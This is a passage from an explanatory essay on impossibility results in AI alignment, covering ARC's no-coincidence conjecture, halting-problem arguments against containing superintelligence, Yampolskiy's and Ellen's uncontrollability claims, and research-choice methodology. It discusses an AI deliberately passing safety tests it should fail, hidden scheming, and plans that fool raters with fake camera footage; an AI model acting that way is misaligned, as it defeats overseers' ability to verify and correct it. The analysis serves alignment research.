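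For each length n, the second kind of oracle either holds one secret string of n bits or holds none, and it confirms a correct guess. If there is a secret string, anyone who knows it can quickly prove that it exists by checking it with the oracle. A program without the string has to guess. With n = 100, a trillion guesses cover fewer than one in 10^18 of the possible strings.

In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier, called natural proofs. Many attempts to show that a function needs a large circuit rely on a property that most functions have, that no easily computed function has, and that a computer can check efficiently from a table of the function's values. Cryptographers believe that pseudorandom functions exist, which are easy to compute but can't be told from random functions by any efficient test. Checking for such a property would be an efficient way to tell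 the two apart. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no argument of this kind can prove P ≠ NP. The barrier therefore rests on an unproven assumption about the same sort of hardness that researchers were trying to prove.

A barrier is weaker than an impossibility result because it leaves the question open, but it saves people from spending years on arguments that can't work. Christiano's primality example can serve a similar purpose informally. If a builder claims to have a fully general way to tell mechanisms apart, applying it to Fermat's test should give a reliable primality test. If it doesn't, the claim is too broad.

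### The no-coincidence conjecture

Christiano's question was hard to attack because nobody could state it exactly. The best-known attempt to state a related idea exactly is the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (February 2025). It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

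ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits is zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. A random circuit is very unlikely to be zero-avoiding. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. The expected number of such cases is about a thousand, and the chance of none is roughly e^(−1024), or one in 10^445. Some circuits are zero-avoiding for an obvious reason, such as the circuit that flips every bit.

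The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that a fast checking program V exists with two properties:

- For every zero-avoiding circuit C, there is a string π, not much longer than C, that makes V accept C. ("Not much longer" means that its length is at most a fixed power of the size of C.)
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no string makes V accept.

One can think of π as an explanation of why C might be zero-avoiding. It needn't be a proof, and V may accept some circuits that aren't zero-avoiding. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n at random. With n = 10, only 1,024 different cases matter, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of violating the property, so the circuit has about a 37% chance of being zero-avoiding. V has to be able to accept it based on that structure alone.

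A single input can show that a circuit is not zero-avoiding, but it isn't clear that every zero-avoiding circuit has a short proof that it is one. The 99% matters because replacing it with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever "yes" answers have short proofs, "no" answers do too. Few complexity theorists believe this, and ARC doesn't either.

A simple reduction links zero-avoidance to NP. Given any circuit D that reads n bits and outputs one bit, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It copies x and y, then copies z if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit is zero-avoiding exactly when D never outputs 1. A fast test for zero-avoidance would therefore give us a fast way to decide whether any given circuit can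 ever output 1, which is an NP-complete problem.

ARC reached this statement after several attempts. In the first, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 for every input, but V could check that well enough by trying a few random inputs. According to a comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC also tried counting triangles in networks of points and lines. That version turned out to be true, but uninteresting because the setting was too simple. The conjecture dates from 2023, and ARC described its belief in it as partly "load-bearing" for its research agenda, although it hadn't worked on the conjecture directly for a while.

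The conjecture concerns the behaviour of a whole circuit, so it doesn't answer Christiano's question about which of two mechanisms produced one particular output. Even if true, it would guarantee only that explanations exist, and a developer would still have to find them. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the worry that an explanation has to cover any hidden scheming by the model, even though scheming doesn't improve its performance in training, without spending effort on countless other irrelevant details.

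### Attempts to prove or refute it

The main technical follow-up, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, tries to raise the 99% by building a stricter checker from V. Given a suitable string, V accepts some circuits that aren't zero-avoiding. Each of these mistakes has a short proof, consisting of the string and an input that shows the circuit isn't zero-avoiding. A fast procedure can therefore turn any circuit C into a new circuit f(C) that fails to be zero-avoiding exactly when C is one of V's mistakes. The stricter checker accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C).

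Every zero-avoiding circuit still passes, because f(C) is then zero-avoiding too. If V wrongly accepts C, f(C) is not zero-avoiding either, so V has some chance of rejecting it. If that chance is one half, each round halves the mistakes, and ten rounds would reduce them from 1% of circuits to about 0.001%. The argument assumes that the chance never falls to zero. This is plausible but unproved, since f might keep producing exactly the circuits that V wrongly accepts. The checker may also become exponentially slower as the permitted share of mistakes shrinks. If it didn't, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

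ARC researchers replied that the stronger version, with its growing cost, seemed plausible to them and wouldn't much reduce their confidence, but they didn't see why the extra assumption should hold. The post's author was inclined to think the conjecture false, and ARC has acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists share that view. *refuting NCP*, a personal page that collects possible evidence against the principle, says it should hold for many compressible systems for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. A later edit concedes that the page's test cases "don't count".

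A proof or refutation of the conjecture is unlikely to come quickly. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may never be possible to rule out a circuit that is zero-avoiding by chance. It might still be possible to write down a particular V that everyone finds convincing. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared, as one would expect whether the conjecture is true or false.

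A refutation would show that any fast checker that rejects 99% of random circuits also rejects some zero-avoiding circuits, whatever string it receives. Some striking regularities would then have no short explanation that a computer could check. The Alignment Research Center wrote that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in the sense it needs, and change direction. It also said the conjecture might be false because of a flaw in its wording unrelated to explanations, in which case it would want to repair the statement.

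Even refuting the conjecture's central idea would not by itself give the breaker a hard case for ELK. The conjecture covers every circuit, including strange ones that no training process would produce, so a refutation wouldn't show that any trained network lacks an explanation. It also wouldn't show that tampering can't be distinguished from honest success. The breaker would still have to describe a predictor that training could produce, whose good-looking forecasts sometimes come from tampering, and show that no efficient algorithm could detect when they do.

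## Checking what an impossibility claim rules out

A result about every possible circuit may not apply to the circuits that training produces. Several well-known claims that alignment is impossible have a similar gap between what someone has proved and what people take the proof to mean. Five questions help to find it:

1. Which systems does the claim cover? Even if no method works for every program, one might work for the programs people would choose to build.
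2. Does it deny only certainty, or high probability as well? Friedl and colleagues' theorem about ELK, for instance, denies only certainty.
3. What information may the method use? No rule based on camera footage can detect a perfect fake, but someone who can handle the stone might.
4. How much computing may it use? Some tasks are impossible only within a time limit, and proofs of this usually rest on an unproved assumption about which problems are hard.
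5. Would the same argument rule out something people already do? If so, either the argument is wrong or its conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

### The argument from the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, one could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor would be wrong about that program.

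Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligent AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligent machine is a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. It must be able to simulate any other program.
2. Containing the machine means preventing it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm people, and letting it act otherwise. This requires a test, Harm(R, D), that always gives the right answer.
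3. For any program T and input I, one can write a program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I.
5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would then solve the halting problem, so no such test can exist.

For example, T could search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and stop if it finds one. HaltHarm is then dangerous only if the conjecture is false, so a test that could determine whether it is dangerous would also settle the conjecture.

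Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to intelligence as well as harm, and conclude that we may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

### What the theorem covers

The proof is correct, but it only rules out a test that works for every program. It doesn't show that there is any particular AI whose safety nobody can establish.

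The paper illustrates this with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping among machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines seemed never to stop, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case by proving that all of them run forever. The general problem is still undecidable, and larger machines will need ever more elaborate methods.

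To apply the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. These assumptions aren't enough to make the question of harm undecidable, because an AI could satisfy them and still be harmless on every input. It could run any program it was given in a sealed part of its memory and never use the harmful operation, whatever the program did. Whether a single machine does harm becomes undecidable only if the behaviour of arbitrary programs can determine the answer.

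The definition of containment is also strict, because the test must approve every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A checker that approves a program only when it has a proof that the program is harmless would refuse the Goldbach version of HaltHarm until someone proved the conjecture. By the theorem, such a checker must sometimes refuse a harmless program, but it never has to approve a harmful one.

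On the second question, the paper limits its claim to certainty. The abstract of the 2016 preprint said that containment is impossible in principle, whereas the 2021 version says "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might, at best, leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because such a rate is typically the share of programs drawn from some distribution that a test gets wrong, and a superintelligence is not a random draw. If it wanted to pass the test, it might try to become one of the programs the test misjudges.

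The theorem is stronger on information and computing because it covers even a test that receives the machine's complete code and the complete state of the world, and that may take any finite amount of time. So the difficulty is different from the one in ELK, where the trainers can't see what they need to know. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to physical computers, since a computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states and must either stop or repeat itself. But this doesn't help in practice, because even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

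The fifth question is the hardest for the argument. If we replace "harms people" with "deletes the user's files", the same proof shows that no test can check every program for that fault. Yet in 2009 a team in Sydney proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification says. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as some used in train scheduling. They argue that it can't help with superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be written in a fully general programming language and take the whole state of the world as input.

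The seL4 team verified a kernel written in C, an ordinary general-purpose language, so the programming language is not the real obstacle. Verifying an advanced AI would be much harder, but for reasons other than the halting problem. Nobody has a formal definition of "harms people", and a trained neural network has no readable design for a proof to follow.

### Systems built to be checkable

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They assume a judge function, a program that returns "true" if an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every possible AI whether all its outputs would pass. But developers can instead build an AI from a few components that provably have the property they want, combining them only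 in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

The paper's simplest example is the property of always stopping. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers always finishes. If the input has L bits, the question is decidable, because one could run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge to every output. But even with 100-bit inputs, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second.

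Checking each output as it appears takes much less work. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a fixed, acceptable answer instead. This guarantees that the combined system passes the judge on every input, though it runs more slowly and loses some useful answers. Melo and colleagues compare this with the filters that AI companies put around chatbots, which have no such guarantee because they are themselves learned.

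A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and developers limit the number of steps in case it never does. An agent that calls the model repeatedly can still run forever, so it needs its own limit. The paper suggests designing agents to always end in one of a small set of final states, perhaps about 32, which specialists could examine one by one.

Melo and colleagues emphasise that a system that always stops isn't necessarily aligned. Stopping only makes it possible in principle to check whether it is aligned, and they expect the judge function to be the main practical difficulty. In the SmartVault, a judge trained on human ratings of footage would approve a plan that ends with convincing fake footage. So this reply answers the objection from the halting problem but makes no progress on ELK.

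### Systems that rewrite themselves

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to Melo and colleagues. He grants that one can check a single finite system by exhaustive search, but makes two objections.

First, checking even one system may take too long. For some specifications the task is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If P ≠ PSPACE, no method can check all these specifications in polynomial time. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that every such method would then need exponential time, but this doesn't follow, because some running times are longer than polynomial and shorter than exponential.

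The second objection relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure. One can check a safety statement for one finite system, but no general method can establish that such a statement holds for all of them. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a self-modifying AI needs the broader guarantee because no one knows what it will turn into. It would need that guarantee if it could turn into anything, but under Melo and colleagues' approach it could make only changes that provably preserve the safety property.

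His main new theorem gives conditions under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The conditions are that "safe" is a property of the function a program computes, and that a computable rule turns each program into its next version. If two programs compute the same function, their next versions must also compute the same function as each other. The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never gives any output must be unsafe, and so must its next version.

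The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time. Whether a program's next version has the same safety status depends only on the function the program computes. The program that gives no output has this property, and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide which programs have the property.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify lasting safety unless a system has stopped changing what it computes, which in his terms makes it narrow AI rather than general AI. This doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out a single method for all programs, but not a proof about one of them. Suppose programs respond to every question with a whole number, and a program is safe if it always gives an answer and the answer is never 0. The rule for making the next version adds 2 to even answers and replaces odd answers with 0. This meets all the theorem's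 conditions, since a program that always answers 1 is safe and its next version isn't. But a program that always answers 2 becomes one that always answers 4, then 6, and so on, so it never stops changing and clearly will never answer 0.

He also argues that using a second AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because a good enough supervisor would itself be a general AI in need of supervision. This is a reasonable worry if the supervisor has to judge any system without help. But if the AI has to supply a proof that its next action is safe, the supervisor can be a short program that checks the proof. Gumbau Mezquita lists this as an available strategy and notes that it prevents the AI from taking safe actions whose proofs are too long. He acknowledges that his theorems don't show that any particular system is unsafe.

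His results about testing depend instead on the checker having limited information. If a checker looks only at a program's behaviour on a finite list of inputs, some program will behave perfectly on that list and badly everywhere else. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but someone who can read a program's code can sometimes prove how it behaves on infinitely many inputs, as with the program that always answers 2.

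### The claim that advanced AI can't be controlled

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader claim. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he presents arguments and evidence that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled". In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, an article for a general audience in Daily Philosophy, he writes that we currently have no idea whether control is possible, but that he believes full control never will be. He is therefore drawing a conclusion from the balance of evidence rather than offering a theorem.

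As part of his case, Yampolskiy says that researchers assume the control problem is solvable, though nobody has established this rigorously. He thinks they should show that it is solvable before spending resources on solving it, which he says is standard practice in computer science.

That standard would have stopped some successful research. Nobody proved that fully homomorphic encryption was possible before Gentry built a plausible scheme, and often the only way to show that a problem can be solved is to solve it. Nancy Lynch's habit of working on an algorithm and an impossibility proof side by side seems a better model. But Yampolskiy is right that the lack of an impossibility proof doesn't justify assuming that a solution exists.

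*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of many limits that might apply to AI, defines system A as controlling system B if A can influence B to bring about one of the states of the universe that A wants. Whether control is possible therefore depends on which states people want. If people would accept any future in which they survive and can still correct their mistakes, there may be a vast number of acceptable states. If they insist on the single best future, control is almost certainly impossible, but they could do without that future.

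A long list of impossibility results can also mislead, for the same reason that a large number of failed proposals can. According to Gumbau Mezquita, the survey itself notes that many impossibility results rely on the same diagonal construction, which, as in Turing's proof, builds something that does the opposite of what a list or predictor implies. Limits that share this source may all be avoidable in the same way, by no longer requiring a method that covers every case.

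The proof shows only that no general procedure can verify every program without error. The conclusion that people can't control advanced AI also requires that no useful advanced AI belongs to a class people can check, and that a small remaining chance of failure would be enough to lose control. Both claims are plausible, and the second might be true of an AI much more capable than people, but neither has been proved. The word "fully" also matters. Pilots don't fully control aircraft, and passengers accept this because the remaining risk is small.

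### Ellen's argument from selection

Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI safety, makes a stronger claim in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*. He argues that artificial general intelligence would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans, and he credits the technical reasoning to Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher. Unlike the halting argument, this one also rules out a high probability of safety. If it is right, no one can give a sound statistical guarantee that the risk of extinction will stay below a reasonable level, and extinction approaches certainty over time.

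Ellen defines the AI in question as self-sufficient learning machinery, which learns and can maintain and replace its own parts without people. His argument doesn't cover systems that depend on human workers for their chips and electricity. It goes roughly as follows:

1. To control such machinery, a controller has to detect the machinery's effects on the world, predict where they will lead, compare this with what is safe, and correct any difference. Sensors and models capture only a tiny part of the effects, so control is always incomplete.
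2. Parts wear out, and the machinery keeps making new ones and learning new code, so its parts vary. Variants whose side effects happen to help them persist and multiply become more common, whatever the machinery's goals are. Ellen calls this substrate-needs convergence.
3. Machines need different conditions from people. Making chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, for example, and chips run best in extreme cold, while people have to stay near room temperature.
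4. The built-in correction misses some harmful variants, and these are the ones that spread. Eventually the environment suits the machinery and people can no longer live in it.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

| Step | What supports it | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Control is incomplete | True of any real control system | A comparison with how much control safety requires |
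| Variants that spread become common | Ordinary evolutionary reasoning | Evidence that the machinery can't copy its parts accurately enough to prevent this |
| Machines need other conditions | Physics and chemistry | A reason why they would change the whole planet and not just their factories |
| Correction fails in the end | Nothing selects for protecting people | A proof, or an estimate of how fast it fails |

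Ellen recognises the first gap and says the question is whether more control is possible than is necessary. He left formal reasoning out of the post to keep it short. His *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes the research programme and lists three things for the field to verify, which are impossibility theorems, theoretical limits on control, and models of the dangerous dynamics.

Ellen's most persistent critic in the comments thinks the ecological argument is valuable but that Ellen weakens it by presenting it as a logical impossibility. The critic points out that machines could use the rest of the solar system, and that organisms with different needs have sometimes ended up in symbiosis. Ellen answers that a population of machines wouldn't make decisions as a group, so even if some left, others would stay because staying would take fewer resources. The critic then points to cows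 in India, which most Hindus have never accepted as food, as an example that suggests communities can resist a material incentive for many generations. Ellen replies that examples from human society don't carry over to self-sufficient machinery.

The exchange doesn't settle the matter, but the critic's best point is about rates. He suggests that a superhumanly robust system might fail so rarely that one would never expect a failure, even on geological timescales. Let c be the chance that control breaks down in a given year. Over n years, the chance of at least one breakdown is

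1 − (1 − c)^n

If c is 1% every year, the chance of a breakdown within 500 years is about 99.3%, but if c is one in a million, it is about 0.05%. In both cases the chance approaches certainty over infinite time, so in that sense Ellen's conclusion is right. *Designing for perpetual control* makes the related point that the longer the period one plans for, the more the problem resembles perpetual control. But if c can keep falling, a breakdown isn't certain even over infinite time. If c starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of a breakdown ever happening is at most 2%. Ellen would have to show that engineers can't make c very small or keep reducing it, which evolutionary reasoning alone doesn't do.

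The human body is a useful comparison for the fifth question. Its cells also copy themselves, and those that multiply faster than they should can crowd out the rest, which is how cancer begins. The body can't detect every such cell, yet it usually keeps them in check for decades. Ellen answers such examples by arguing that evolution favoured bodies with good defences, but nothing would favour machines that protect people at a cost to themselves, so selection would tend to remove whatever protections people had built in. This difference is real and gives a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't prove that protection is impossible.

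### What follows for policy

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude only that there are mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk, and they propose no policy. They do quote Yampolskiy's 2012 advice never to let a confined AI out of its box under any circumstances. Ellen thinks that uncontainability alone is reason enough never to come close to building general AI. When his critic objected that the argument shows at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice, he replied that this would also justify restricting AI companies.

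An impossibility result that rules out only certainty doesn't by itself justify a ban. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge or a vaccine will never kill anyone, and people use both because the risk is small compared with the benefit. If developers could reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe to one in a billion, a proof that they can't reduce it to zero would hardly matter. The case against building the system would be strong even without a proof if the best they could do were one in ten. The decision depends on an estimate of the risk, and none of these theorems provides one. They do imply that regulators shouldn't believe anyone who claims to have a test that certifies every AI without error.

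Ellen's claim that nobody can put a bound on the risk would matter much more if he could prove it. Even then, an inability to prove that a risk is below 1% wouldn't show that it is above 1%. Someone could still reasonably argue that developers should have to establish a bound before they build anything that might cause human extinction. That argument doesn't need an impossibility theorem, because it concerns who should carry the burden of proof.

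Ellen also proposes, more modestly, that funders who have spent tens of millions of dollars assuming that control is possible should spend a few million investigating whether it is impossible. This makes sense even to someone who rejects the rest of his argument, because the lack of an impossibility proof is weak evidence that control is possible until people have looked for one.

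## Deciding whether to continue, restate the problem or stop

Researchers with a long list of failures and no impossibility proof still have to choose what to work on next. Christiano describes how he chooses in *My research methodology*. If he can't yet tell a failure story for some class of algorithms, he tries to break the whole class. If he can't break it, he fills in more detail, because a detailed algorithm is easier to break than a vague one. He would implement a precise algorithm that he still couldn't break. More often all his algorithms look doomed, and he then works through four steps:

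1. Invent a new algorithm, using the failure stories as a guide to what it has to handle.
2. If nothing new comes to mind, go back to the failure stories and add detail, to see whether they contradict themselves or something known about the world.
3. If a story depends on something odd, add an assumption that rules it out, and discard every story that violates the assumption.
4. If the stories survive and there are still no new algorithms, try to unify them into an account of why alignment could be impossible.

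His example for the third step is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with trustworthy AI could do whatever an AI with bad goals could do to gain lasting influence.

The first step produced the sequence of methods he describes. Training on human ratings of predicted footage failed because a plan could fool the raters. The next idea was to give the raters AI assistants, as in debate and in iterated amplification, where people and AI assistants together supply the judgements that train the next AI. In the failure story for these methods, an AI finds its model of the world by searching through a huge amount of video, and the search is too complex to divide into pieces that assistants could handle. The model might then predict things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer, and the assistants would have no way to extract those predictions. The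 response was imitative generalization, which searches only among models that people can use.

The order goes from small changes to large ones, since a new algorithm leaves the formulation alone, an added assumption changes it, and a case for impossibility may end the search. Christiano doesn't say how long to spend on each step, and his own experience shows how hard this is to judge. Rohin Shah reminded him of an early objection that amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if the helpers knew only one of them. Christiano remembered discussing this example at a workshop in about 2016, but until mid-2017 he thought that something like amplification might work without too many big changes. He told Shah that he had probably always been able to tell a story about how it might fail, and that there is no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

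His one informal test of the problem itself is to keep asking whether the current version still feels as if it should obviously be solvable. In 2021 he thought this had not yet led him into a dead end. Losing that feeling would be a reason to move to the fourth step, but keeping it is only weak evidence that the problem is solvable, since many people who tried to trisect the angle must have had it too.

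### The options

Christiano's steps mostly keep the goal and change the method or the assumptions. A researcher can also ask for less, run experiments, or work on something else. Different findings favour each choice:

| Option | What favours it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the formulation | Each new counterexample needs a new assumption, and nobody has combined them into one hard case | ELK at the end of 2021 |
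| Allow more information or methods | The failed methods all lacked the same piece of information, and someone could supply it | Watching a network train as well as reading its final weights |
| Accept a weaker guarantee | The counterexamples are improbable, and people could live with a small risk | Quantilizers, described below |
| Turn to experiments | Players disagree about what training will in fact produce | The dispute between Turner and Demski, below |
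| Leave the problem | A proof covers every method one would use, or a solution would come too late | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2024 |

A quantilizer is an example of a system with a weaker guarantee. An ordinary optimiser picks the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from the actions that some trusted source, such as a careful person, might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of them. This can make any outcome at most 100 times as likely as it would be under the trusted source. If the trusted source would cause a disaster once in a million times, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand. It may perform worse than an ordinary optimiser, because the best action may be one that the trusted source would almost never take. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski recommends quantilizers as a pattern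 for other work. They assume little about what a disaster would be, and the theory specifies how much optimisation is too much.

Demski also describes a sign that the problem needs better definitions before anyone proposes more methods. If players keep running into the same unclear words, such as "agent", "values" or "optimization", confusion about those words may be blocking them. An impossibility proof also needs an exact statement of the problem, so clarifying the terms is useful whether or not the problem is solvable.

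He considers small technical objections a good sign, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was hopeless should have produced a counterexample to the whole plan. A breaker who can object only to a detail has implicitly accepted the outline, and the builder should then make the argument more formal.

### Turner and Demski

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained in a comment on Demski's essay that players end up in a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. He would prefer players to ask which training settings would lead an AI to model its own training and pursue reward. In his diamond example, he conjectures that a network that has just finished learning from recorded data won't model its own training in detail. The first rewards would then strengthen its concept of a diamond, which might keep circuits that model the training process from ever developing. He admits he may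 be wrong, but doesn't think that possibility justifies a very complicated training scheme.

Demski answered that the builder can make this argument within the game, and compared the game to a search through a tree of ideas. Each counterexample lowers the estimated value of a branch without removing it, so players can return to it later.

He also points out that a builder may argue for a probable conclusion instead of a certain one. Suppose a plan works as long as at least one of ten tossed coins lands heads. The breaker's counterexample is ten tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, far too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the all-tails counterexample would be too improbable to matter. One improbable counterexample can still be worrying if the breaker could clearly produce many others like it, because together they may be probable.

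Turner accepted much of this. He said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and agreed that he was mainly arguing that experiments can settle some of the uncertainty. Demski agreed that if a counterexample exposes a testable assumption, the builder's next move can be to test it.

Three disagreements remained:

- Demski doubts that experiments on today's networks show much about far more capable ones. He compares it to trying to learn what lies beyond the next hill by examining this side of it. Turner thinks experiments could narrow the uncertainty substantially.
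- Demski thinks a large enough network may contain, even before training, small parts that already model the training process, so training has to select against them. Turner expects early training to strengthen simple features first, and these then steer what the network learns later. Demski said that he would regard the problem of hidden bad goals as basically solved if someone had a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process. He knew of several attempts to find one and none that had succeeded.
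- Turner argues that the breaker's objection proves too much. It applies to every loss function, even a perfect one, so anyone who accepts it should conclude that no loss function is safe. Demski thinks training will probably need loss functions that look inside the network instead of only at its outputs.

The third disagreement comes down to whether developers can predict which capable agent training will produce. If they can't, Friedl and colleagues' theorem supports the breaker for methods that use only evidence from behaviour. Turner argues that developers could learn to predict it. Whether they can do so for a network much more capable than any they have tested is the same question as in the first disagreement, and playing more rounds of the game can't settle it.

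ARC concedes part of Turner's point. It says on its website that ruling out algorithms on paper may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models, and it accepts this drawback because the method lets researchers consider many ideas quickly.

### Lakatos's test

Researchers can nearly always save an idea from a counterexample by changing something, so they need a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed one around 1970. He called a research programme progressive if its repairs predict something new and some of those predictions turn out to be true, and degenerating if its repairs only explain away the latest failure. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found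 Neptune close to that position. If astronomers had said only that something unknown was disturbing Uranus, they would still have saved the theory, but observers would not have known where to look.

ARC's recent work contains a repair of each kind. ARC hopes to find an explanation for every surprising behaviour of a neural network, but some behaviours have none. A language model expects "Obama" after "Barack" because its training text contains that pairing, and nothing in its computation explains why. ARC set such facts aside as empirical regularities. It was once willing to include some facts that follow from logic alone, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, objected in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that it wasn't clear where the exceptions would stop. If ARC can accept the value of a queen without explanation, perhaps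 it can also accept "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to", and accepting that could hide a deceptive model. With an exception this flexible, ARC could excuse any failure to find an explanation.

In 2026 Christiano replied that ARC had given up the exception for purely computational systems. Only facts about data from an unknown source may go unexplained. So it should be possible to calculate from a chess network's workings how much losing its queen lowers its chance of beating a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing a set of games. He wrote that if ARC fails, it won't be able to say "it's all an empirical regularity".

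The new claim rules something out, which the old one hardly did, so it passes the first half of Lakatos's test. It hasn't passed the second half, because nobody has made such a calculation for a network like that. Christiano admits that the change makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious. Lakatos didn't think a bad record meant people had to stop at once, since a degenerating programme can recover, but he expected its supporters to be honest about the record.

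### What another fifty attempts are worth

Lakatos's test gives no odds. The three-hypothesis example from earlier does. After 30 independent failures, "easy" stands at 2%, "hard" at 45% and "impossible" at 53%. If the problem is easy, 50 more independent attempts almost certainly include a success. If it is hard, with a 1 in 200 chance per attempt, they include one with probability 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%. The overall chance is

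0.02 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.22 ≈ 0.12

Suppose a rival project would take the same time and has a 30% chance of success, compared with 12% for continuing. Continuing is the better choice only if a solution would be worth more than about 2.5 times as much as the rival's success. This is easy to believe for a problem like worst-case alignment, and the 53% chance that the problem is impossible doesn't change the decision by itself.

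The deadline can change it. Christiano expects the practical work on a method to dwarf the theoretical work, even if the theory is good. If it takes a long time to turn a solution on paper into something developers can use, only the early attempts count:

| Time needed to put a solution into practice | Attempts that count | Chance of a useful solution | How many times the rival's value a solution must have |
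|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 12% | 2.5 |
| As long as 30 attempts | 20 | 6.3% | 4.8 |
| As long as 40 attempts | 10 | 3.7% | 8.2 |

Doubling the number of attempts to 100 raises the chance of success only from 12% to 20%. The chance that the next attempt succeeds was 3.5% at the start, fell to 0.45% after 30 failures, and would be 0.2% after 80. Most of the early fall comes from ruling out the "easy" case.

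These figures all depend on guesses. If "hard" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt instead of 1 in 200, the 12% would be about 4%. If the 50 attempts overlapped so much that they were equivalent to 10 independent ones, the 12% would be 3.7%.

The calculation so far gives no value to a proof of impossibility. Suppose the team uses 10 of its 50 attempts to look for a proof, each with a 5% chance of success if the problem is impossible. The chance of finding one is 0.53 × (1 − 0.95^10), or about 21%. The other 40 attempts have a 10.4% chance of finding a solution, less than two percentage points below the chance with all 50. Splitting the attempts is therefore better than using them all to look for a solution if a proof is worth more than about 9% as much as a solution. If a proof is worth a quarter as much, the combined plan beats the rival when a solution is worth more than 1.9 times as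 much as the rival's success, compared with 2.5 times without the search for a proof.

A proof is worth that much only if someone would act on it. Friedl and colleagues' theorem is worth a lot to a team that planned to rely on better training labels, but little to one that already intended to look inside the model. The 5% chance is also much too high for some problems. If the difficulty comes from limits on computation, an unconditional proof might require settling P versus NP. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, the 10 attempts would find a proof about 0.5% of the time, and they would be worthwhile only if a proof were more than three times as valuable as a solution.

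### MIRI leaves technical research

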